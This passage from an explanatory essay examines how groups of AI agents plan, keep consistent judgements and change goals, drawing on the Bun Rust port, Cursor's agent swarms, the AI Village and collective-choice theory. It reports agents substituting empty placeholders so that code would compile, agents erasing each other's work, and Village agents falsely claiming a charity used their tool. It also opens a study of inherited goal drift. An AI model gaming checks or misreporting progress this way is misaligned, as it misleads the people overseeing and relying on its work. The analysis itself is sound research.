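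People still changed the plan between runs of the browser project. An early version didn't support JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and its design turned out to be unsuitable for a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which didn't mention JavaScript, so the agents couldn't plan for it. A good contractor might have asked whether the browser would ever need it, but Lin observes that agents tend to follow even bad instructions to the end.

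A later run gives better evidence of long-term planning. The agents split the browser's code into many self-contained packages, which badly broke the program, and got it working again within a few days. Afterwards they spent far less time waiting for the code to compile. An agent with foresight would sometimes accept temporary damage like this for a later benefit. But the restructuring shows that the group looked ahead only if a planner chose it, and Lin doesn't say whether a planner did or his team asked for it.

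The problem of separate views returned when there were several planners. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a test from July 2026 in which agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In one run of the older system, planners without information about each other's work designed the same things in different ways, which left the program with three separate SQL packages. The run accumulated more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused it after almost two hours. The new system, using the same model, had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

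Cursor made several changes, and two of them closely match what the theory would suggest. Planners now have to make sure that no two branches of the project decide the same question, which reduces how much one agent's best choice depends on another's. They also record decisions in shared design documents, and a separate agent reconciles documents that contradict each other. An agent can break central code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why, and the others then read the comment and adapt their own parts.

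After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite the agents knew nothing about, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All runs of the new system later reached 100%, and each cost between $1,339 and $10,565. Cursor designed both systems and the test, and some of the models were its own. Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change helped.

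### The Bun port

A person made the most detailed plan, which was for rewriting Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The port took 11 days in May 2026, used about 64 Claude agents at its peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

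Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each task, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections.

About two minutes into the full run, agents with the same job began running commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, then divided the agents among four copies of the code. The agents didn't negotiate a solution themselves. Later, when Sumner wanted every package to compile, agents substituted empty placeholders for functions that caused errors. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

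The agents carried out long stretches of work alone. After they resolved circular dependencies between packages, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared, and the agents worked through these while Sumner's team slept. The finished version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, but it introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's model. Willison found a preview of the new version inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping it. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the feat would require an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

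The port required less foresight from the agents than its size suggests. The old program already showed what the new one should do, and the tests checked whether it did. Sumner made most of the decisions with long-term consequences, such as whether to port everything at once.

### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

The AI Village gives its agents much vaguer goals, such as reducing global poverty. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, started the project with four agents that ran for two hours a day. About a year later it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day, on goals that last one to three weeks. The organisers usually set the goal and the agents plan together in a group chat, though every few weeks each agent can choose its own goal. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

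In one case, the organisers let the agents ask people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's ideas and added time capsules, environmental sensors, a dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Within five minutes, they had a plan too complicated to carry out. Each addition made some sense given the previous ones, but nobody compared the plan with what the group could do. Members could scale a plan back, as Gemini had done early on, but no rule required anyone to.

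Memory caused a slower kind of failure. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save, and when its memory gets too long, it writes a shorter version. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the reasons for them or doubts about them. An agent that inherits a step in a long plan without the reason for it can't easily tell when the step has stopped being useful. The agents also wrote guides and lists of lessons learned, then failed to consult them and learned the same lessons again.

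Agents also misjudged their progress. During the poverty project, they treated a charity's polite rejection as evidence that their benefits checker was useful, and later claimed in messages that the charity was using it. At other times they stopped early, and the organisers had to add automatic reminders for idle agents.

Kozobarich emphasises that the Village is not a controlled experiment. Some of its most striking failures involve models from 2025, and newer models may plan better. She expects many basic mistakes to disappear as models improve, but not necessarily those that arise from how agents work together.

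| Project | Size and duration | Cost | Who made the plan | Who changed it | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 16 agents, two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Carlini set the goal and some roles, and agents chose tasks | Mostly Carlini | Anthropic researcher |
| Cursor's browser | Several hundred agents at peak, about a week | No dollar figure given | Planner agents, for a goal set by Cursor | Planner agents during the run, Cursor's team between runs | Cursor |
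| Bun port | About 64 agents at peak, 11 days | About $165,000 | Sumner, with Claude | Sumner, with Claude | Bun's creator, now at Anthropic |
| AI Village | 4 to 27 agents, one to three weeks per goal | No figure given | Agents in a group chat, usually for a set goal | The agents | Outside observer |

The three software projects went better than the Village's, but their developers chose which projects to write about. The developers are fairly candid about what went wrong, but their accounts are poor evidence of how often such projects fail altogether.

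### Could a market of agents plan ahead?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a group can coordinate its plans without a central planner. Knowledge about an economy is scattered among many people in incomplete and contradictory pieces, so no central planner can gather it all. In a market, people make their own plans, and they learn enough from prices about everyone else's situation to adjust them. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* applies this argument to AI agents.

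Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives the example of tin. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why. Prices can also reflect expected future scarcity. Suppose a large tin mine will close in five years and only a few traders know. They buy tin now to sell later, which raises today's price. A factory owner who has never heard of the mine then switches to another metal.

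This is foresight by the test in the first section, because the factory owner would probably keep using tin today if the mine were going to close in fifty years instead. The foresight also seems to belong partly to the group. The traders don't know which factories can easily do without tin, and the factory owners don't know about the mine, yet the market responds to both facts. Unlike a team with a lead agent, the market has no member who gathers all the information and does the thinking.

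However, the market anticipates only what some member can profit from anticipating. Suppose every fishing crew in an open sea correctly predicts that the fish will run out. Each crew then has a reason to catch as many as possible before the others do, so the prediction makes the fish run out sooner. A group that compared its possible futures and could act on the comparison would fish less. Traders and crews compare predictions about their own affairs, but no part of the market does this for the outcome of their combined activity.

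None of the four projects used prices, and prices probably would not have helped much. A price conveys little more than how scarce something is, while two planners working on the same part of a database need to know about each other's designs to avoid making them incompatible. Lin instead compares Cursor's teams to firms, citing the economist Ronald Coase, who explained firms by the cost of coordinating.

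Hayek's objection to central planning also applies less directly to AI agents, since a planner can read anything the agents write down. But it can't read all of it, so Cursor's planners depend on reports from the agents below them.

### A group that plans, or a planner with helpers?

So far, the evidence mostly shows planners working with helpers. In the Bun port, the planner was a person working with Claude. The compiler team completed a long project with little long-term planning, because the agents could keep using Carlini's tests to decide what to do next. The Village's agents planned as a group, but they did it badly in the cases Kozobarich describes.

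Cursor's later system is the best candidate for a group that plans. Subplanners are fully responsible for their parts, so no single agent needs to hold the whole plan in detail, and a worker's discovery can change a planner's decision. Having one agent at the top is not enough to rule the system out, because most human organisations that plan also have one person at the top.

However, Lin suspects that the system scales well mainly because each agent has less to keep track of. If so, the other agents may mainly make up for one planner's limited memory. He ran two models alone on the SQLite task, but he graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality. It is therefore unclear whether the group planned better than one agent would have.

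Researchers could test this by placing a requirement that makes an attractive early design unworkable in a late chapter of the manual that only one worker reads. They would check whether that worker's report leads the root planner to change the design before the problem appears, and whether a single agent with the same budget avoids the problem as often.

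## Can a group keep consistent judgements and priorities over time?

A group that works for weeks has to keep its later decisions consistent with its earlier ones. Cursor's planners kept shared design documents to do this, but the system still needed an agent to reconcile documents that contradicted each other. Better records can prevent many contradictions but not all, because a group can contradict itself even when every member is perfectly consistent. Two theorems from the study of collective choice show this, one for a group's judgements at a single moment and the other for its plans over time.

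### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose three agents have to decide whether to delay a software release. They judge two claims, *p* ("the new code has a security flaw") and *q* ("we should delay the release"). They also judge "if *p* then *q*", which in standard logic is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
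| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

B thinks the flaw is real but too minor to justify a delay. C would delay the release for a flaw but doesn't think there is one. Each agent's views are consistent, but different majorities hold that there is a flaw, that a flaw would justify a delay, and that there should be no delay. This is the discursive dilemma, discussed earlier in connection with group agents. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where the verdict can depend on whether the judges vote on each legal issue or directly on the verdict.

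List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, asked whether a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. They considered a group of at least two members who judge at least two separate propositions, the combination "both *p* and *q*", and the negations of all these. Other logical links, such as "if *p* then *q*", lead to a similar result. They wanted a rule with these properties:

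- It works for any combination of members' views, provided each member's own views are complete and logically consistent (*universal domain*).
- It ignores who holds which view (*anonymity*).
- It treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters always get the same verdict (*systematicity*).
- The group accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts.

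No rule has all of these properties, and the release example shows why. Two agents accept *p*, two accept "if *p* then *q*", and two accept "not *q*", so anonymity and systematicity require the same verdict on all three. If the group accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it also contradicts itself, because it has to accept "not *p*" and the negation of "if *p* then *q*", which is true only if *p* is true. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also covers other rules, such as those that require two-thirds support.

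### Deciding the premises first

The most attractive solution is to drop systematicity. The group votes only on the premises, *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and derives the rest from them. In the example, it accepts both premises, so it delays the release.

This gives the group reasons for what it does. If someone showed that the flaw wasn't real, the vote on *p* would change and so would the decision, which is how a deliberating group should respond. A direct vote on the release produces a decision but no agreed reasons that anyone could challenge.

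However, the group may act on a conclusion that its members reject. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so voting on the conditions separately commits them to it. A team of AI agents that voted this way could carry out a plan that none of its agents thought was right.

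The procedure also needs somebody to decide which propositions are the premises, and logic doesn't settle that. The same three agents reach three different positions on the release, all of them consistent:

| The group votes on | It then concludes |
|---|---|
| *p* and "if *p* then *q*" | There is a flaw, so it delays the release |
| *p* and *q* | There is a flaw, but a flaw doesn't justify a delay |
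| "if *p* then *q*" and *q* | A flaw would justify a delay, so there is no flaw |

Whoever writes the list of questions can therefore choose the outcome without changing anyone's mind. In an AI team, that is usually the designer or an orchestrator. The last row is the most worrying, because the group rejects a factual belief that most of its members hold. With longer lists, the premises also have to be logically independent, or the votes on them can contradict each other.

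Groups can end up using this procedure by accident. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes affect which answers are consistent. If it treats those votes as binding, the order of the votes determines its premises, and a different order might have led to a different programme. The party could also reopen an earlier decision. A team of agents can do that sensibly only if its records show which decisions it voted on and which it derived from others.

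### Other ways out of the dilemma

A group also avoids the dilemma if its members' views fall into a suitable pattern. List proved that majority voting stays consistent in a group with an odd number of members if they can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The member in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's judgements are the same as that member's. The three agents in the release example can't be lined up this way, because each is alone against the other two on some proposition and so can't be in the middle.

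A designer can't count on this pattern, and discussion may not produce it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers 1,980 runs in which five language-model agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. Discussion spread the agents' views further apart, whereas human deliberation tends to bring views closer together. Widely spread views can still line up, so this result doesn't rule out the pattern.

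Agents may also agree only in what they write. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used a tool that reads concepts from a model's internal activity to examine agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. It found that in three of four models, some of these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. Strengthening that premise inside the model brought back the original answer only in the Qwen models, so it is unclear how much the premise affects what the other models do next. But a later question that depends on the same premise could bring the disagreement back.

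Another option is to drop anonymity and give one member the last word. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which this member steps in only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal. Some language-model groups already work roughly like this. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) prompts a representative agent to review the other agents' answers and settle on a single, coherent conclusion. The coherence then comes from one agent, which the others advise.

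The group can also leave some questions open. If it votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, it will never contradict itself. With three propositions, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and because that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. But three agents would have to be unanimous, and in the release example no proposition has unanimous support, so the group would decide nothing. With ten linked propositions, each would need the support of more than 90% of the members.

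Finally, a group could tolerate the contradiction, but List and Pettit doubt that contradictory judgements could guide action. An agent that read the group's verdicts on the flaw and the link would delay the release, while an agent that read only the verdict on whether to delay would go ahead.

### Plans that a group abandons

Economists describe patience with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit that will arrive next year. Suppose a group has two members, one with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. For the first member, a unit that will arrive in two years is worth 0.25 today. The group averages the two members' valuations with equal weight.

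If the group can have 10 units now or 13 next year, it takes the 10, because

13 × (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 9.1.

Now suppose it considers the same choice ten years ahead, between 10 units in year ten and 13 in year eleven. The values today are

10 × (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰)/2 ≈ 1.75 and 13 × (0.5¹¹ + 0.9¹¹)/2 ≈ 2.04,

so it plans to wait for the 13. But once year ten arrives, the choice is again between 10 now and 13 next year, and the group takes the 10.

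The impatient member would always take the 10, and the patient member would always wait for the 13. Ten years ahead, however, both options are worth almost nothing to the impatient member, so the patient member effectively decides. As the date approaches, the impatient member begins to care again. The group switches to the 10 in year nine, when the 10 is worth 7.00 and the 13 is worth 6.89. The group has learned nothing that would justify the switch, though an observer might mistake it for goal revision.

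Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that a group has a *present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is available soon, whenever it adds up its members' values with fixed weights and at least two members with nonzero weight have different discount factors. They assumed that all members value each year's amount in the same way.

Giving the group its own discount factor, such as 0.7, would make it take the 10 every time and never abandon a plan. Jackson and Yariv accept that an average factor works for single payments like these, but their main theorem, in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), is about streams of benefits over several periods.

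### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

In the theorem, all members share the same stream *C* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, …), and member *i* values it at

*U*ᵢ(*C*) = Σₜ *δ*ᵢᵗ *u*ᵢ(*c*ₜ),

where *δ*ᵢ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and *u*ᵢ is the benefit that the member gets from a given amount. More is always better, and *u*ᵢ is smooth. The group also ranks streams by a smooth function, which has to meet two conditions.

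*Unanimity* means that if all members prefer one stream to another, so does the group. *Time consistency* means that the group's ranking of two streams does not change if both start one period later, after the same first period, and does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

A group can meet these conditions only by using the discount factor of one of its members. If members who share a discount factor always value amounts in the same way too, the group's ranking must be identical to that of one member, a dictator. Different groups can have different dictators. If all members have the same discount factor, the problem does not arise, and the group can average their benefits in each period.

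The example of the two members above shows what goes wrong with 0.7. Suppose a new plan gives them 4.7 more units this year, 14 fewer next year and 10 more the year after, and that benefits are proportional to units.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 − 7.0 + 2.5 = 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 |

Both members want the new plan, but a group with a discount factor of 0.7 rejects it. The impatient member likes the early gain and the patient member likes the late one, but a discount factor between theirs puts too much weight on the loss in the middle. Jackson and Yariv's proof shows how to build such a case for any group discount factor that no member has.

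Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, three members with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 compare a current plan X with two alternatives. Y adds 1 unit in the first year, removes 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Z adds 2, removes 6 and adds 3.

| | Factor 0 | Factor ½ | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

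A majority prefers plan Y to plan X, a majority prefers Z to Y, and a majority prefers X to Z, so the group could keep replacing its plan forever. In the pollution simulation described earlier, countries that followed their median voter behaved much like single agents, but they were choosing a single quantity at a single time. The member with the median discount factor does not determine the group's choice in the same way when plans spread costs and benefits across several years.

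### Keeping a plan by changing the weights

The theorem contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires the group to judge the future in the same way at every date. A group can keep its plans without doing this. If member *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ, its weight in year *t* should be

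*w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢᵗ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*δ*ⱼᵗ.

In the worked example, the impatient member's weight falls from 50% to about 0.3% by year ten. The group then values the 13 at about 11.7, so it waits, as it had planned.

The drawback is that impatient members lose nearly all their influence. Millner and Heal think this can be fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit money at 60. Ada quickly spends her half, while Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a planner who gave the twins equal weight at every date would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object, since Ada has already enjoyed her half. The argument is weaker in the example of the 10 and the 13, where the impatient member gets nothing early in return for its lost influence.

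Millner and Heal also describe a country that finds oil, where each generation decides how much to extract. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh and so overturn earlier plans. A team whose agents start every session without memories resembles this case more than that of the twins, unless its records preserve the original weights and the date on which they applied.

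The same problem can arise inside a single AI agent that serves several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, always working is worth 3.00, and always playing is worth 1.00. So the agent plays at the first step and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three plans.

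Pitis's solution is similar to Millner and Heal's. The agent stores one extra number, a weight, for each objective and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is now worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work.

But an agent that follows this rule perfectly keeps acting on its first preferences forever. Pitis considers this a strong argument against complete consistency over long periods, and proposes letting the influence of old preferences fade. He tests this with an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play. If old preferences never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its original standards but ignores the change in its preferences. If old preferences keep 90% of their influence at each step, the agent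 plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by its original standards, compared with 2.635 if it ignores its past preferences entirely.

Other economists keep the group's judgement fixed and weaken a different condition. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) cites two papers that avoid the impossibility by weakening unanimity. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) instead looks for stopping decisions that the group will still want to carry out when the time comes. In the worked example, such a group would assume from the start that it will take the 10. It would predict its future choices correctly, but it would give up the plan it now prefers.

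### Do the theorems apply to AI groups?

Both theorems apply only to groups whose members differ. If identical copies of a model had the same instructions and information and always gave the same answer, the group would be as consistent as one copy. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this randomness alone can produce the discursive dilemma.

Suppose each copy accepts *p* with probability 0.6 and, independently, accepts *q* with probability 0.6. It accepts "both *p* and *q*" only if it accepts each, so with probability 0.36. If the copies decide by majority vote, a group of three has about a 12% chance of accepting *p* and *q* separately but rejecting the combination. For a group of 101, the chance is about 96%. It rises because adding copies makes each majority more predictable, and the most likely majorities are inconsistent with each other. If *p* and *q*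 are both true, the large group will almost certainly be right about each premise and wrong about the combination, which is a good argument for voting on premises.

In practice, copies also differ in what they have read. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) notes that when each agent sees only some of the messages, the group can agree on an answer that the majority did not hold at first. Designers also have reasons to want agents that differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups that mixed different models made smaller errors after deliberating, while groups of clones gained nothing. The groups that benefit most from discussion may therefore be the most exposed to the dilemma.

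Few researchers have tested whether groups of language models make consistent judgements. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, taught the theory as a way for artificial agents to reach consensus, but experiments with language models usually involve one answer to one question. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a prompt removes the explanations from a list of complete solutions, and agents vote for the best one. The group never takes a position on the reasons, so the experiment would not reveal a contradiction between its reasons and its conclusion. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares how well voting, consensus and a judge perform on a task, but does not test whether each method's answers to linked questions are consistent.

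Flechtner's study comes closest to testing this. It measured *intersubjective consistency*, roughly whether members who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. Discussion improved this only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The measure compares members' views with each other, so a group could score well and still reach contradictory verdicts by majority vote. A direct test would have the agents vote on every premise and conclusion separately, then count the contradictions under different voting rules.

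The theorem about time applies less obviously, because it is unclear whether language-model agents have stable discount factors. Copies with the same instructions may well be equally patient, in which case the theorem creates no difficulty. But their patience can differ if they have different roles. An agent told to finish this week's features and one told to keep the code easy to maintain for years will disagree about delays, much as the two members above do. If an agent's patience also changes with the wording of a prompt, the group will probably be less consistent than the theorem implies, since Jackson and Yariv assume perfectly consistent members.

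Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made each choice only once, so the experiment showed how they ranked plans at one moment, not whether they would abandon a plan later. To test that in an AI team, researchers would have to ask the team for a plan, let it carry out the first part, and then offer it the remaining choices again with no new information except the date.

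## How can a group change its goals?

It is inconsistent for a group to abandon a plan only because time has passed, but never changing its goals may do more damage, because goals can turn out to be impossible, pointless or harmful. The reason for a change is the important thing, and it is often hard to tell from what the group does afterwards.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a team of AI agents manages a reservoir for some farmers, who want it full for irrigation, and for a town downstream, which wants it low enough to catch floodwater. One summer the team starts to let more water out. At least four different changes could explain this:

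- *Replacing a subgoal.* The team had been saving water for a trial of new irrigation pipes. The trial turns out to be impossible this year, so the team goes back to its usual releases. What it wants for the farmers and the town is the same as before.
- *Reweighting priorities.* The team used to give the farmers and the town equal weight, and it now gives the town more.
- *Amending a shared goal by a procedure.* The team's written goals didn't mention the river, and its members vote to add a minimum flow for the fish.
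- *Goal drift.* Each new agent reads its predecessor's log, which is mostly about keeping the water level steady. After some months the agents treat a steady level as the point of the job, although nobody decided this, and they release water whenever it rises.

Any of these changes except drift could be goal revision, if the group made it for a good reason. A vote doesn't guarantee a good reason, since members can vote for bad ones. Replacing a subgoal is the easiest change to justify, because the group can check whether the subgoal still serves the larger goal. The group can't check a *final goal* this way, because a final goal is one it doesn't pursue for the sake of another.

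### Joint persistent goals

Around 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out when members of a team may drop a shared goal. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, which is coordinated by signs but is not teamwork, with a convoy, which acts more like a single agent.

In an example from *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. If each only intends to play his part, A might realise that he doesn't know where B lives and speed off without a word. Even if both drivers were considerate, B might pull over because of engine trouble, and A might conclude that B now knew the way and drive on.

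The pair can't be treated as a single agent that keeps its goal until both drivers know the goal is achieved or impossible. One driver usually finds out first, and he can't sincerely pursue a goal he believes is impossible. Letting the agreement lapse as soon as the drivers stop sharing a belief doesn't work either, because any uncertainty about the other driver would then end it.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is the *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have such a goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if:

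1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true. (Both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on.)
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, that it is impossible or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each of them either still has *p* as a goal or has privately learned that it is achieved or impossible and wants to make this known to both.

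The third condition creates a duty to tell the others. When B recognises his street, his commitment to the convoy becomes a commitment to letting A know, so he can't just turn off. Each driver can therefore keep going without constantly checking on the other, because he can count on being told if his effort has become useless.

### STEAM

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Milind Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a system that applied this theory. Tambe's software pilots flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises, in attack companies of up to eight. Before STEAM, the pilots relied on coordination plans that programmers wrote for each situation, and they failed in ways nobody had anticipated. In one exercise, a commander broke off a battle and flew home without its company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest waited indefinitely for its report.

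STEAM replaced many of these special plans with about 300 general rules about teamwork. Each pilot keeps its own copy of what the team mutually believes, and each team activity has conditions under which it counts as achieved, impossible or irrelevant. If a pilot privately learns that one of these conditions holds, it normally has to tell the team before the activity can end. In one of Tambe's examples, a pilot sees enemy tanks on the way home. It tells the company where the tanks are and that it should evade them instead of following the flight plan, so the whole team changes its subgoal together.

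The pilots also replan together when a member fails. If the only scout crashes, the others work out that scouting has become impossible, look for a member who can take over, and announce the new assignment. If there is no substitute, they abandon the mission as a team.

Messages have a cost, especially near an enemy, so a pilot reports the end of an activity only if

*τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*,

where *τ* is the probability that its teammates don't already know, *C*ₘ is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and *C* is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 5 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something. For tanks, where confusion might cost 100, the left side is 10 and the pilot speaks up. For a landmark on the route, where it might cost 20, the left side is 2 and the pilot stays quiet. STEAM itself used rough values such as "low" and "high".

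### Goals that the rule can't question

Suppose the reservoir team has a joint persistent goal of keeping the reservoir at least 80% full until September, because the farmers need the water. In July, one agent notices that the river below the dam is drying up and the fish are dying. The team has not achieved its goal but still can, and the farmers still need the water, so under the rule the team has no grounds for dropping the goal. The agent could mention the fish, but the others would have no duty to reconsider.

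The reason *q* offers a possible way out. Levesque and colleagues usually treat it as a higher goal, but they note that it could also be an expiry date or the absence of an unresolvable disagreement. A designer could broaden it to "this goal is still worth pursuing", and the team could then drop the goal once all its members believed it was no longer worth pursuing. But the rule includes no method for reaching that belief, which is the hard part. STEAM has no such method either. Its programmers specify the conditions for ending each activity, and a team leader settles any disagreement.

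Levesque and colleagues defend this stubbornness. They argue that if agents quit whenever they suspected a partner had given up, their joint effort would collapse, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma both do worse when each plays safe. The argument is convincing for doubts about a partner but less so for doubts about the goal, because a team could keep working while it discussed whether to continue.

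### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

A group can also keep everyone's goals as they are and change how much each one counts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies a machine that acts for two parties with different goals and beliefs. The parties choose its policy in advance and want one that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party judges the policies by its own beliefs.

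Critch proved that such a machine must choose each action to maximise

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, and *P* is the probability that the party's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed so far. *E* is the party's expected utility from the action, by its own beliefs. A party whose predictions prove more accurate has a higher *P*, so its goals count for more.

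Suppose the town and the farmers start with equal weights. The town thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9, and the farmers think it is 0.3.

| | Town | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight × probability of rain | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| New weight if it rains | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight × probability of no rain | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| New weight if it stays dry | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new weights, so after rain the town's weight is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and the farmers' is 0.25. Suppose releasing some water is worth 4 to the town and −6 to the farmers, each by its own estimate. With equal weights, the weighted total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the machine keeps the water. After the rain, the weighted total is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the machine releases it.

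The weights would shift towards the town after a wet day even if rain had nothing to do with floods or with anyone's goals. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, although neither cares about the colour.

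A robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both of them. If the weights are fairly equal, it always splits the cake, and if one person's weight is more than twice the other's, it always gives that person everything.

The proof treats the starting weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss. The toss determines which of the two parties has true beliefs, and that party's goals are the ones to serve. For each Pareto optimal policy, there are some odds that make it the best policy for a machine that doesn't know how the coin landed. As the machine sees which party predicts better, it updates its odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

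### Revision or an old bargain?

The shift in weights looks a little like goal revision, because the machine serves different ends as evidence arrives. Critch suggests that an agent built this way might feel that it was "finding an answer" to a moral question. Someone who believes that observation can settle moral questions might even take the imaginary coin literally and ask which party's goals are correct.

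However, Critch calls the coin a fiction. Rain is no evidence that the town's goals are better than the farmers', because the town might be excellent at forecasting and still selfish about water. The parties chose the policy at the start, including what it would do after rain, so the shift settles a bet they made and isn't goal drift.

The bet can also give one party almost all the influence. If the parties make the same forecasts every day and it rains five days in a row, the town's weight becomes 3⁵ = 243 times the farmers'. The farmers then have less than half a percent of the influence, even though nobody has argued against irrigation. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add that such contracts could help negotiations only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. The farmers would have an obvious motive to reopen theirs, a problem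 similar to the time inconsistency in the previous section.

The farmers could begin to revise their goals if they reopened the discussion and offered reasons, such as a crop failure that neither side had imagined. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have finished such discussions, know each other's beliefs, and have decided not to change their own any further. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change.

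### How one agent can pick up another's drift

Language-model agents can change goals without any bargain. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. Emails from stakeholders and other messages pressed them to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The researchers measured drift as

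0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money,

so a fund with 80% of its money in line with the goal scores 0.2, and one that has completely switched scores 1.

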